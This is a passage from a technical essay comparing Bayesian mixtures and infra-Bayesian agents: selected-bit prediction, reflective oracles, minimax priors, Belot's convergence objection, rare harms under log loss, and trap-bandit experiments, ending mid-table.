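A mixture of just two hypotheses can learn the law in this way. Under the first, which has a prior weight of 1/1024, the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin flips. Under the second, all the bits are fair coin flips. Suppose the even bits are all 0, while a process far too complex for the learner produces the odd ones, so that neither hypothesis describes the odd bits correctly. Both hypotheses give every odd bit a probability of 1/2, so the odd bits never change the weights. Each even bit doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis. After ten even bits, the learner gives the next one a 0.75 probability of being 0, and after twenty,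 a 0.9995 probability. Its total log loss on the even bits never exceeds 10 bits.

An infra-Bayesian who knew the law and wanted to minimise log loss would end up making the same forecasts as the mixture. If she gives an odd bit a probability $q$ of being 1, her worst-case loss is the larger of $-\log_2 q$ and $-\log_2(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$. The mixture is also at least as fragile as the law, since a single exception would rule out the first of its two hypotheses.

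### Can Solomonoff induction learn the even bits?

In the two-hypothesis example, someone had to think of the even bits in advance. Solomonoff induction avoids this by mixing all computable hypotheses, which gives every computable rule about the even bits some weight. But if the odd bits are not computable, the true sequence is outside its hypothesis class.

The loss bound alone does not show that the mixture learns the rule that even bits are 0. Compared with the hypothesis that the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin flips, the mixture loses at most a constant number of extra bits in total. But it may do better than coin flipping on the odd bits, if they are partly predictable. If this saves 1,000 bits, the mixture could lose 1,000 more on the even bits without violating the bound. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of how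 this might happen. The odd bits could spell out in Morse code that a certain even bit will be an exception to the rule and, each time that prediction fails, spell out a new prediction about a later even bit.

In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) settled a question that had been open for six years by proving that Solomonoff induction eventually learns to predict the predictable bits of such messages. Their theorem covers any computable rule that sometimes predicts the next bit and sometimes abstains. If the rule predicts infinitely often and is right every time it predicts, the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit converges to one at those positions. The other bits can be arbitrary. The result also applies to classification, where the learner sees an image, predicts its label and then sees the right label. There may well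 be a simple rule that takes images to labels, even if no simple process generates the images.

The theorem holds only for a normalised version of Solomonoff induction. Some programs in the mixture eventually stop producing output, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 for the next bit add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the sequence ends. Normalising rescales the two probabilities to add up to one. Without this step, the theorem fails even for the rule that each bit in an even position repeats the bit before it. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence that obeys this rule, but on which the probability of the correct bit in even positions does not converge to one, because some probability remains on the sequence ending. In most other results, this missing probability makes no difference.

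Their proof relied on an unpublished result that they knew from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of it, and proved bounds on the speed of learning by a different method. Suppose a program of $k$ bits can check the pattern, and define the error at each position the pattern fixes as the probability given to the wrong bit. The sum of the squared errors is then at most of order $k^4\,4^k$, so the errors go to zero. But for a 20-bit program, this bound exceeds $10^{17}$ even before constants.

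For classification, the bound is much better. If the classifier runs within a fixed time limit, the sum of squared errors is at most of order $k^3(\log k)^4$, or a few million for 20 bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a similar bound holds for patterns in general. They also show that for some patterns the plain sum of the errors grows without limit, though slowly. When the whole sequence is computable, the sum is at most about $0.69k$ plus a constant.

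So far the rules have had no exceptions. Suppose instead that each even bit is 0 with probability 0.9, independently of everything else, while the odd bits are arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the forecast for the even bits converges to 0.9, and Matolcsi conjectures that it does. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, answers the question for a different version of Solomonoff induction but says it remains open for the ordinary one. Her version also avoids a more basic objection to Bayesian agents.

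### Predictors that belong to their own class

Kosoy's two reasons for irreflexivity were that an agent could defy a perfect model of itself and that a mixture requires more computation than any of its hypotheses. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid both problems, at least in theory.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A program can ask whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above a threshold $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$, answers no if it is below $p$, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$.

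Random answers prevent the paradox. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would make that probability 0 and a definite no would make it 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

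The second reason is that a reflective oracle allows a class of processes to include a good predictor for that same class. As Kusum explains, the forecasts of ordinary Solomonoff induction are not computable, so the predictor is outside the class of computable processes. Giving every program an ordinary oracle, such as one for the halting problem, does not solve this, because the best predictor for the larger class then needs a still stronger oracle. But the processes that programs with a reflective oracle can generate include a predictor that gives every sequence at least as high a probability as a mixture of the whole class does.

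*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applies this answer to agents that model one another. In Kosoy and Pathak's game, Alice's best strategy may lie outside the class of strategies that Bob considers, and vice versa. With a reflective oracle, the class can contain all computable strategies and the best strategies of Bayesians who have a prior over that same class. Alice and Bob can then each assign positive probability to the other's actual strategy.

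Kusum's result shows that such a predictor can also learn from partial rules. Each rule sets lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1, and the limits can depend on everything seen so far. For example, a rule might put the probability between 0.85 and 0.95 at every even position and leave it unrestricted at every odd one. If the true process obeys the rule, the forecasts converge to the permitted range with probability one, even if no program could generate the process. The noisy even bits are the special case where the two limits are equal.

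The proof compares the predictor with a corrected copy of itself. Whenever the predictor's forecast is outside the permitted range, the copy moves it to the nearest limit, so a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.85 if 0.85 is the lower limit. This lowers the expected log loss wherever in the range the true probability lies. A program with the oracle can make the correction, so the copy belongs to the hypothesis class, and the predictor's total expected log loss can exceed the copy's by at most a constant. This limits how often forecasts can miss the range by a given margin. If the length of the rule's description and a fixed constant add up to 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. The argument does not work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because correcting an uncomputable forecast does not in general produce a computable hypothesis.

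So one Bayesian predictor can do much of what Kosoy's 2017 forecaster does. Kosoy's theorem covers a wider range of incomplete models, while Kusum's gives a bound on the errors. Her predictor is also calibrated on every sequence, without any assumption about where the sequence comes from. Roughly, if it gives 1 a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 infinitely often, then the share of 1s on those occasions ends up in or very near that range. (The precise statement gives less weight to forecasts near the two ends.)

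No computer can run a reflective oracle. The best available ones are limit computable: a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until it eventually settles, but it can never detect that this has happened. So the construction shows that self-reference alone doesn't force a Bayesian to leave the truth out of the mixture, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's practical point that the world is more complex than anything a real agent can compute.

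Logical induction is closer to a real algorithm. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a ticket on a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. For example, if no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the distant digits of pi, the price of a ticket on one of those digits being 7 tends towards 10 cents.

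A trader can bet on a single regularity and ignore everything else, so it works more like a law than a complete hypothesis. Kosoy's forecaster similarly uses its own market of gamblers. The logical induction algorithm can also price statements about its own prices. One such statement is that its own price today is below 50 cents. At any price below 50 cents the statement is true and traders would buy, and at any price above 50 cents it is false and they would sell. Over a series of such statements, one for each day, the price converges to 50 cents.

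Logical induction assigns a single probability to each statement, but it isn't a Bayesian mixture. It has no prior over complete descriptions of the world and doesn't update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It is computable but far too slow to use, and its main guarantees hold only in the limit.

### Priors that reproduce worst-case choices

An agent with good forecasts still needs a rule for choosing a policy. It could maximise expected value, or it could choose the policy with the best worst case, called the maximin policy. Under certain conditions, the maximin policy also maximises expected value for some prior, and this argument from game theory suggests that the two rules are more alike than they seem.

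COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the two environments used earlier to illustrate updating, make a good example. If the coin lands tails, the agent should always say "tails". After heads, COPY rewards "heads" and REVERSE HEADS rewards "tails". Suppose the agent may now randomise, and says "heads" after heads with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

$$0.5+0.5p\ \text{ in COPY},\qquad 0.75-0.5p\ \text{ in REVERSE HEADS}.$$

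The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at $p=\tfrac14$, which guarantees 0.625. Without randomising, the best guarantee was 0.5.

A Bayesian gives each environment a probability. The table shows her expected reward from each answer after heads, assuming she says "tails" after tails.

| Prior probability of COPY | Saying "heads" after heads | Saying "tails" after heads | Better of the two |
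|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 3/4 | 0.8125 | 0.5625 | 0.8125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column is lowest, at 0.625, when the prior is 1/2, which is therefore the least favourable prior. This minimum equals the best guarantee. John von Neumann proved in 1928, in his minimax theorem, that the two are always equal when both sides have finitely many options and can randomise. The maximin policy is then optimal for the least favourable prior, because it earns at least the guaranteed amount in every environment and no policy has a higher expected reward than that under this prior.

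Larger problems need further conditions. According to Ryabko, it is enough that the possible strategies form a compact space (roughly, a closed and bounded one) and that losses do not jump upwards in the limit as strategies converge. His own prediction problem does not meet these conditions under the most natural notion of convergence. Some strategy in that problem achieves the best possible worst case, but it is still not known whether a worst possible prior exists.

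Where the theorem applies, a Bayesian can say that worst-case reasoning is just expected-value reasoning with a cautious prior. She can also update by Bayes' rule, without carrying over the value of branches that didn't happen. In the example, seeing heads leaves her prior at 1/2, and saying "heads" a quarter of the time is still among her best options.

However, it is only one of them, because with a prior of 1/2, every value of $p$ gives her an expected reward of 0.625. Always saying "heads" after heads has the same expected reward, but a worst case of 0.25. The prior gives her no reason to prefer the cautious policy, so she would have to pick it for some other reason and remember it after the toss.

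The argument also holds only if the agent can randomise in a way the environment cannot predict. Suppose one option pays 1 in the first of two environments and 0 in the second, another pays 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and a third pays 0.4 in both. An agent that can't randomise gets its highest guaranteed payoff from the third option. But no prior makes that option optimal, because one of the other two always has an expected value of at least 0.5.

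Omega's bets are a similar case. If Ingrid had a coin that Omega could not predict, betting at random would guarantee her an average gain of 5 cents a round, so she would no longer refuse. The least favourable prior would then be that Omega chooses its questions at random, which is in effect what Bob believes. Without such a coin, refusing gives Ingrid the best worst case, but no single distribution over the answers and Omega's choices makes refusing optimal.

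A deeper objection is that the least favourable prior depends on the payoffs. Suppose COPY paid only 0.5 for correctly saying "heads". The agent's expected reward in COPY becomes $0.5+0.25p$, the best guarantee falls to about 0.583, and the least favourable prior gives COPY a probability of 2/3. The agent would now have to consider COPY twice as likely as REVERSE HEADS, although it has learned only that COPY pays less. That should not change its belief about which environment is real. The prior is better understood as a way of calculating the cautious policy, and the agent has to calculate a new prior whenever its goals change.

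This objection partly applies to infra-Bayesianism too, because its updated weights also depend on payoffs. But the initial credal set in the example contains COPY, REVERSE HEADS and their mixtures regardless of the rewards, so an agent can state its uncertainty once and use it for any goal.

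## Where the guarantees of a rich mixture stop

The loss bound for a Bayesian mixture compares the mixture only with hypotheses that have positive prior weight. It limits total log loss, not any particular error, and it applies to forecasts, not actions. Each restriction leaves a gap, and convex sets of distributions help with fewer of these gaps than one might expect.

### Classes too large to weight

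Ryabko's first theorem covers uncountable classes that contain the true process. His second concerns data from outside the class, where the learner treats the hypotheses as experts and tries to predict almost as well as the best of them. For some classes a predictor can do this, but no Bayesian mixture of the experts can.

His construction uses sequences of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s tends to some $p$ below 1/2. Each such sequence has its own expert. As long as the data match the sequence, its expert gives the next symbol a probability $p$ of being 1. After the first mismatch, the expert predicts an endless run of a third symbol, 2, which never appears in the real data. On its own sequence, an expert loses

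$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per symbol in the long run, which is 0.5 bits for $p=0.11$.

A learner can match the best expert by ignoring them all and always giving 1 a probability of $p$. A mixture of the experts gives the first $n$ symbols the probability

$$\varphi(x_{1:n})=\beta_p(x_{1:n})\,W(x_{1:n}),$$

where $\beta_p$ is the probability under independent flips with bias $p$, and $W$ is the total prior weight of the experts whose sequences begin this way. The first factor costs about $h(p)\,n$ bits. The second costs about as much again, because there are roughly $2^{h(p)n}$ likely beginnings and the prior has to spread its weight over them. Averaged over these sequences, every mixture therefore loses at least $2h(p)$ bits per symbol. With $p=0.11$, a run of 1,000 symbols costs the constant forecaster about 500 bits and the mixture about 1,000, which is no better than treating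 0 and 1 as equally likely. Ryabko argues that other ways of combining the experts fail too, because each expert gives its own sequence so little probability that there is no room for a further penalty.

The theorem does not apply to countable classes, including the class of all computable hypotheses, because every member can have a positive weight. But against an expert with a prior weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the loss bound allows a million bits of extra loss, so it is useless for the first million symbols. It is better to add the constant forecaster to the class.

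The credal set of all these experts doesn't help an infra-Bayesian, because every expert is certain that 2s will eventually appear, so the law the set expresses is false. A true law might rule out 2s and require between 10% and 12% of the symbols in every block of 10,000 to be 1s. A forecaster who minimised her worst-case log loss under this law would lose about 0.53 bits per symbol. But a Bayesian who follows Ryabko's advice and puts all the sequences that obey the law into her class can do just as well in the long run.

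### Questions about the infinite future

A learner with good forecasts may still never settle a question about the sequence as a whole. Joseph Doob proved in 1953 that a Bayesian's probability for any such hypothesis converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of sequences to which her own prior gives probability zero. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, shows that this set can be large in another sense. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

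No finite amount of data can settle whether a sequence of bits ends in an endless run of 0s. Suppose a learner gives weight 1/2 to fair coin flips and 1/2 to sequences of $N$ fair coin flips followed by 0s forever, where $N$ is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. The learner then sees a sequence with 1s in positions 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on, each position being twice the last one plus 2, and 0s everywhere else.

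| Bits seen | Latest bit | Probability of an endless run of 0s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 1 | 0.0000002 |

Each run of 0s lasts just long enough for the learner to assign a high probability to the 1s having stopped. Then another 1 arrives and that probability falls, and this cycle repeats forever.

Belot's construction does the same to any prior that he calls open-minded, meaning that further data can always push the probability to either side of 1/2. Any other prior fails because, after some finite string of bits, it stays on one side of 1/2 whatever comes next, even though the true answer could still be either. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences, and any finite string can be continued into one of them.

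Belot shows that, for open-minded priors, failure is typical in a topological sense. If two people build a sequence by taking turns adding blocks of bits of any length, the second can ensure that the learner fails on it, whatever the first does. Yet the learner must assign probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails, and Belot objects that Bayesianism makes this confidence compulsory. Failure need not be typical in other senses, however. For instance, fair coin flips have probability zero of producing a sequence on which the learner in the table fails.

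Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Belot's argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's theory of rational choice doesn't require this rule. Elga gave a prior that breaks it and assigns probability one to its own failure to converge to the truth.

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, doubt that this kind of modesty is worth having. They show that some of these priors can lead a learner to become certain of a falsehood, which feels exactly like being certain of a truth. Having admitted the possibility in advance makes no difference to her later decisions. Ordinary priors can have the same problem with anything they assign probability 1 from the start. For example, the earlier learner that assumes its coin has a fixed bias is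 certain that the share of heads will settle down, and it remains certain even on the doubling runs of heads and tails, where the share never settles.

These failures matter less to a learner that only needs good forecasts. The total loss of the learner in the table is never more than 1 bit above that of a forecaster who treats every bit as a coin flip. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) similarly argues that Belot's concerns largely disappear when the number of observations is large but finite.

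Weatherson (2015) argues in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* that Belot's argument is good against Bayesians with a single prior but does not neatly extend to those who use sets of probabilities. This only partly fits infra-Bayesianism. A credal set is closed, and every sequence is a limit of sequences that end in 0s, since one can copy its first $n$ bits, add 0s forever and let $n$ grow. The law "the sequence ends in an endless run of 0s" therefore permits everything, as does the law "anything may happen". An infra-Bayesian who holds it doesn't claim that she will find out whether the sequence ends that way, but she can't express that question as a law either. She could set a deadline, such as "only 0s after the millionth bit". She could also adopt the learner's prior from the table, since a single distribution is also a law, but then she would change her mind forever,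 as the learner does.

### Harms too rare to affect the score

Log loss is a poor measure of errors about rare events. Suppose an action causes some harm one time in 1,000, and a hypothesis puts the chance at one in a million. The expected extra loss of this hypothesis per step is

$$0.001\log_2\frac{0.001}{0.000001}+0.999\log_2\frac{0.999}{0.999999}\approx0.00997-0.00144\approx0.0085\text{ bits}.$$

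For comparison, giving a fair coin a 55% chance of heads adds an expected 0.0073 bits of log loss per toss. Log loss penalises the two errors about equally, even though the other error understates a danger a thousandfold.

If the class also contains the true rate, the learner eventually corrects the error. A prior weight of 1/1024 puts the true hypothesis 10 bits behind, and at 0.0085 bits per step it catches up after about 1,200 steps on average. The evidence comes almost entirely from the harms. Each harm multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by 1,000, while each step without harm lowers them by about 0.1%. If these are the only two hypotheses, the mixture's forecast starts at about two in a million. If the first harm arrives at step 1,000, the forecast rises to about one in 3,800, and a second harm soon afterwards would bring it close to one in 1,000.

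So the learner needs to experience the harm once or twice before its forecasts are any good, which is too late if the harm is a trap. The mixture's loss bound cannot prevent this, because a loss of 10 bits can come from giving a single event a probability about 1,000 times too low.

The error can persist if no hypothesis is right about everything. Suppose harm occurs on about one step in 1,000. Hypothesis A has this rate right and hypothesis B puts it at one in a million, but A loses 0.01 bits more per step than B on everything else. B is then ahead by about 0.0015 bits per step on average. After a million steps, B leads by nearly 1,500 bits, and the mixture's forecast of harm is still one in a million. A richer class would contain a third hypothesis that combined A's rate of harm with B's other forecasts, and the posterior would move to that one. Rich classes are therefore valuable here,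 as the Bayesian answer claims, but the learner still needs the class to contain the right combination.

A credal set can make an agent cautious before it has seen any harm. Suppose an action gains 1 point but risks a harm that loses 10,000. A Bayesian who puts the probability of harm at two in a million expects to lose 0.02 points to it, so she takes the action. An infra-Bayesian whose credal set allows any rate between one in a million and one in 1,000 has a worst-case expected loss of 10 points, so she refuses. The Bayesian would also refuse if she gave the higher rate a weight of more than about 10%. The infra-Bayesian doesn't need to choose a weight, which is useful for safety designs that rely on an upper limit on the probability of harm. But someone still has to include the higher rate in the set. If the set's upper limit were one in a million, the infra-Bayesian would take the action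 too.

Learning about rare harms is no easier with laws. Appel and Kosoy's limit on their estimator's total error is about 12.2 in the earlier example with 1,000 laws. That limit would allow the estimated probability of a harm to stay at one in a million for more than 10,000 steps when the true law requires one in 1,000. The estimator may well do better, but its guarantee also concerns total error and gives little assurance about any single rare event.

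### When the agent acts on its forecasts

An agent can't test its forecasts about actions it never takes, such as the hungry bird's forecast about the second lever. Using convex sets of distributions doesn't provide the missing observations. If the bird judged the second lever by its worst case, a 10% chance of a seed, it would have even less reason to try it. Learning algorithms for both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents therefore have to make sure that the agent explores.

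Even an agent that explores can go wrong if the environment is outside its class. Matolcsi constructs a case in which the agent loses 1 point for the bad action, nothing for the good action, and 10 points every time it observes a 1. The observations do not depend on the actions, so the agent should always take the good action. But it gives some weight to hypotheses in which the bad action leads to more 0s.

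The agent experiments and finds no such effect. Then it notices that its observations spell out a message in Morse code. The message says that the agent's actions have not mattered so far, but that if it takes the bad action until turn 1,000, it will get 1,000 turns of 0s. The agent does so, and the 0s never come. A new message says that the last one was a lie and that taking the bad action until turn 10,000 will bring 10,000 turns of 0s, and so on.

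Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that for each of these promises it has a hypothesis under which the promise is true, and that its other hypotheses make such messages extremely unlikely. Each time it reads a new message, it can then give the promise a probability of at least 1/2. At turn $t$, another bad action costs 1 point now and, if the promise is true, saves 10 points at about turn $10t$. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per turn, this is worthwhile if

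$$\tfrac12\times10\,\gamma^{9t}>1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad t<\frac{\ln5}{9\ln(1/\gamma)}\approx\frac{0.18}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent takes the bad action for about 18% of its expected lifespan of $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns. With $\gamma=0.9999$, that is about 1,800 turns out of 10,000. A longer lifespan does not reduce this share. If the promised saving per compliant turn were 1,000 points instead of 10, the share would be about 69%.

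None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, since every promise is about a limited number of turns. The class is therefore learnable, and the Bayes-optimal policy learns it. The guarantee fails in an environment that breaks one promise after another, because the class does not contain that environment. A bound on log loss gives little protection, because a broken promise can add as little as 1 bit to the mixture's loss. Ten broken promises might add only 10 bits, and the tenth would keep a sufficiently patient agent on the bad action until turn $10^{12}$.

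Matolcsi admits that this prior is contrived. He expects a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's to do better, because it should give about the same probability to the hypothesis that the agent gets the reward for doing what the message asks as to the hypothesis that it gets the reward for doing the opposite. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues about predictable bits gives some support to this, but it covers only prediction. Matolcsi is unsure whether it also applies to an agent that can be tempted by large future rewards.

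An infra-Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises the average of its laws' values under a prior, can fall for the same trick. This requires an equally contrived prior, with high weights on laws that force Murphy to send the messages and keep the promises, and little or no weight on other laws that require such messages. If Murphy were free to choose, it would produce only 1s, since the agent loses 10 points for each. So the agent can explain the messages only by a law that forces Murphy to send them, and under that law the bad action is worth taking. Matolcsi thinks that a simplicity prior over laws might solve this, but that the corresponding Bayesian prior might too.

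Laws give the agent a guarantee about its rewards that a mixture's loss bound does not, but the guarantee can be odd. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, a shorter post by Matolcsi, considers an agent that guesses the bits of the square-free sequence and whose class contains the law that every fourth bit is 0. The agent is sure to guess at least a quarter of the bits correctly, but not necessarily the fourth bits. It could guess 1 every time, which is right about 61% of the time but wrong on every fourth bit. A Bayesian mixture that included a hypothesis in which every fourth bit is 0 and the others are coin flips would learn to predict the fourth bits correctly.

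Matolcsi is only moderately satisfied with this result. Kosoy replies that overall success matters more than any particular guess, and that a wrong guess on one bit might make other bits easier to guess. This is reasonable if the guesses are actions that can affect what follows, but less reassuring if someone else needs to rely on the forecasts for a different purpose. The rates of learning are also less settled for laws. *New paper infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, which announced Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, acknowledges that these are not quite as tight as the classical bounds they generalise.

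### What a computable learner leaves out

The mixtures with the strongest guarantees are not computable. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) therefore follows its survey of Bayesian performance guarantees with negative results. No computable predictor can replace Solomonoff induction, because every computable predictor of bits does badly on some computable sequence. One such sequence always continues with the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or with 0 if the probabilities are equal. The predictor then has a log loss of at least 1 bit at every step. But a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and applying this rule, so some computable hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty.

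A computable mixture therefore has to leave this hypothesis out, because including it would make the mixture's loss bound false. In practice it leaves out much more. Limiting the length and running time of the programs in the mixture makes Solomonoff induction computable, but it also puts an environment that needs as much computing as the mixture itself far outside the class, as irreflexivity implies.

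The same construction defeats an infra-Bayesian agent that guesses bits deterministically, since an environment that runs the agent can make every guess wrong. This doesn't contradict any guarantee the agent had, because such an environment satisfies only laws that permit a score of zero.

Suppose instead that the environment makes each odd bit the opposite of the agent's guess and every even bit 0. It still requires more computing than the agent has, because it contains a copy of the agent, but an agent that learns that the even bits are always 0 will get about half its guesses right.

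A Bayesian can also do well here with a false hypothesis. The two-hypothesis mixture from the previous section treats the odd bits as coin flips, so it would still learn that the even bits are zero. Making no assumption about the odd bits matters when the agent acts, because an agent that believes they are random may accept bets on them that the environment can make it lose.

A computable prior over laws thus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the agent still has to leave out every law that takes too much computing to use. For example, every thousandth bit might depend on the earlier bits through a calculation that would take the agent a century. Leaving out this law wouldn't make the simpler laws false, but the agent would miss a real regularity and get a weaker guarantee than a more powerful agent could.

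Laws can also take more computation to use than ordinary hypotheses. For prediction, a Bayesian can already run a mixture of 1,000 simple hypotheses by keeping 1,000 weights and updating each after every observation. In the comments on his shorter post, Matolcsi doubted that infra-Bayesian decisions are very tractable and noted that little research had been done on the question. Kosoy and Pathak have since found an efficient algorithm, but only for a narrow range of laws.

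## What worst-case reasoning costs and who chooses the set

An infra-Bayesian agent gives up some expected reward in exchange for a guaranteed minimum. Ingrid, for example, passes up 5 cents a round if Omega chooses its questions by tossing a coin. Whether this is a good trade depends mostly on what the agent's laws permit, which someone has to decide.

### When a little still helps

One worry about planning for the worst case is that the worst case is nearly always a catastrophe. Anyone could have a fatal stroke in the next minute, but few people plan their day around it. Infra-Bayesianism partly answers this worry because a law under which the agent's actions make no difference has no effect on its choice, however good or bad the outcome.

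This no longer works if some action still helps a little in the worst case. Suppose a gambler can spend the evening playing the slot machines or calling her parents, and a meteor might hit the casino at midnight. If no meteor comes, playing is worth 0.8 and calling is worth 0.5. If the meteor comes, playing is worth nothing, but calling is worth 0.1 because she will have said goodbye.

| How the gambler represents the meteor | Playing | Calling | Choice |
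|---|---|---|---|
| A separate law with weight 5%, under which both options are worth 0 | 0.76 | 0.475 | play |
| A separate law with weight 5%, under which calling is worth 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.48 | play |
| One law that permits the meteor or an ordinary evening | 0 | 0.1 | call |

In the last row, the gambler would still call every evening if saying goodbye were worth only 0.001, because Murphy can make playing worthless.

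The remedy is to give the meteor a law of its own with a small weight. The gambler then calls instead of playing only if that weight is above 75%. She would still make a quick call before playing, even at a weight of 5%, if it lowers her payoff by 0.001 on an ordinary evening and raises it by 0.1 if the meteor comes. These choices seem sensible, but the weight is an ordinary probability, so the gambler avoids paralysis by being a Bayesian about meteors. Astronomers can supply a rough frequency for meteors. For a disaster without such a record, a designer has to either make up a weight or let the disaster dominate the agent's decisions.

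Small differences under hopeless laws can be useful. In Matolcsi's first example with the square-free sequence, the law "anything may happen" rules out a policy with a bad habit only because the bad action loses 1 point whatever Murphy does. An agent that ignored such a small difference could not use this law to rule out the policy.

### What to do with good luck

Matolcsi's hot-stove story describes the opposite problem, in which an agent has better luck than any of its laws can explain. Once enough good things have happened, the agent can touch a stove that it knows will burn it and still satisfy the regret bound.

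In the comments on *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy first replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring. Under some hypothesis, touching it is sometimes good, and a learner has to test such hypotheses. She argued that the behaviour looks foolish only because we already know about stoves, and that early experiments with chemicals, which led to fertilisers, medicines and plastics, may have looked just as foolish.

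Matolcsi answered that the agent in his story has already finished exploring. It has burned its hand many times, which would normally guarantee that it avoids the stove, but it loses that guarantee because the weather improves. He accepts that this may be unavoidable but still finds it weird.

Kosoy then gave an example that reduces the problem to two actions and two observations. A bad observation costs 1 point and a good one costs nothing. One action is free and the other costs 0.1 points. The agent's only law is "anything may happen". Compare two policies:

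- The first always takes the free action.
- The second takes the free action, except that it takes the costly one after a good observation.

Murphy does best against either policy by producing only bad observations, so both policies lose 1 point per step in the worst case, and both are optimal under the law. But if half of the real observations are good, whatever the agent does, the first policy loses 0.5 points per step and the second loses 0.55. The second policy loses the extra points only when observations are good, and no regret bound for this law can reflect that loss.

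In some worlds that satisfy the law, though, the costly action brings about good observations, so the second policy could be the better one. Kosoy considered excluding those worlds with a law under which observations never depend on actions, but expressing such a law requires hiding part of the world's state from Murphy. She suspected that the approach might also need randomness that Murphy can't observe, which would take away at least some of the theory's ability to handle predictors like Omega.

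She tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove. A rich enough prior always allows some way that touching the stove could help, so the agent never fully learns that touching it doesn't help. An agent with a perfect model of its environment could stop exploring, but it would also never be surprised.

This is a reasonable defence of the agent's rationality, but Matolcsi's point about guarantees still holds. Someone who needs the agent to stay away from the stove gains little from knowing the agent had a reason to touch it, especially if the burn is a trap. Matolcsi calls the guarantees currently available for general environments "pretty weak", although he finds it plausible that the theory brings us closer to better ones.

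### The interval bandit and the trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues present their 2026 program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Two of their experiments measure what an agent loses by being cautious.

The first is the bandit whose arms have reward probabilities of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, with new values at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, whatever rewards it has seen. Its regret against the better arm is at most 0.3 per step, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian who is certain that arm 1 is better always pulls it, and its regret can reach 0.5 per step, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. Over 1,000 steps, the worst-case regret is 300 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 500 for the Bayesian.

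So the infra-Bayesian agent has the lower worst-case regret of the two, though a Bayesian with a uniform prior would match it. An agent that pulled arm 1 at random three times out of eight would do better still, with a worst case of about 0.19 per step, provided the mechanism can't predict its individual pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't randomise because it maximises guaranteed reward rather than minimising worst-case regret against the better arm. Arm 2 guarantees 0.4 per step, while the random policy guarantees only about 0.36.

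In the second experiment, the trap bandit, the agent can learn something from its rewards. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000 instead. The infra-Bayesian agent and the Bayesian agents it is compared with all start with even odds on which arm is which. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, while the Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky.

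The table shows the results for agents that always choose the arm that currently looks best to them.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
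| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

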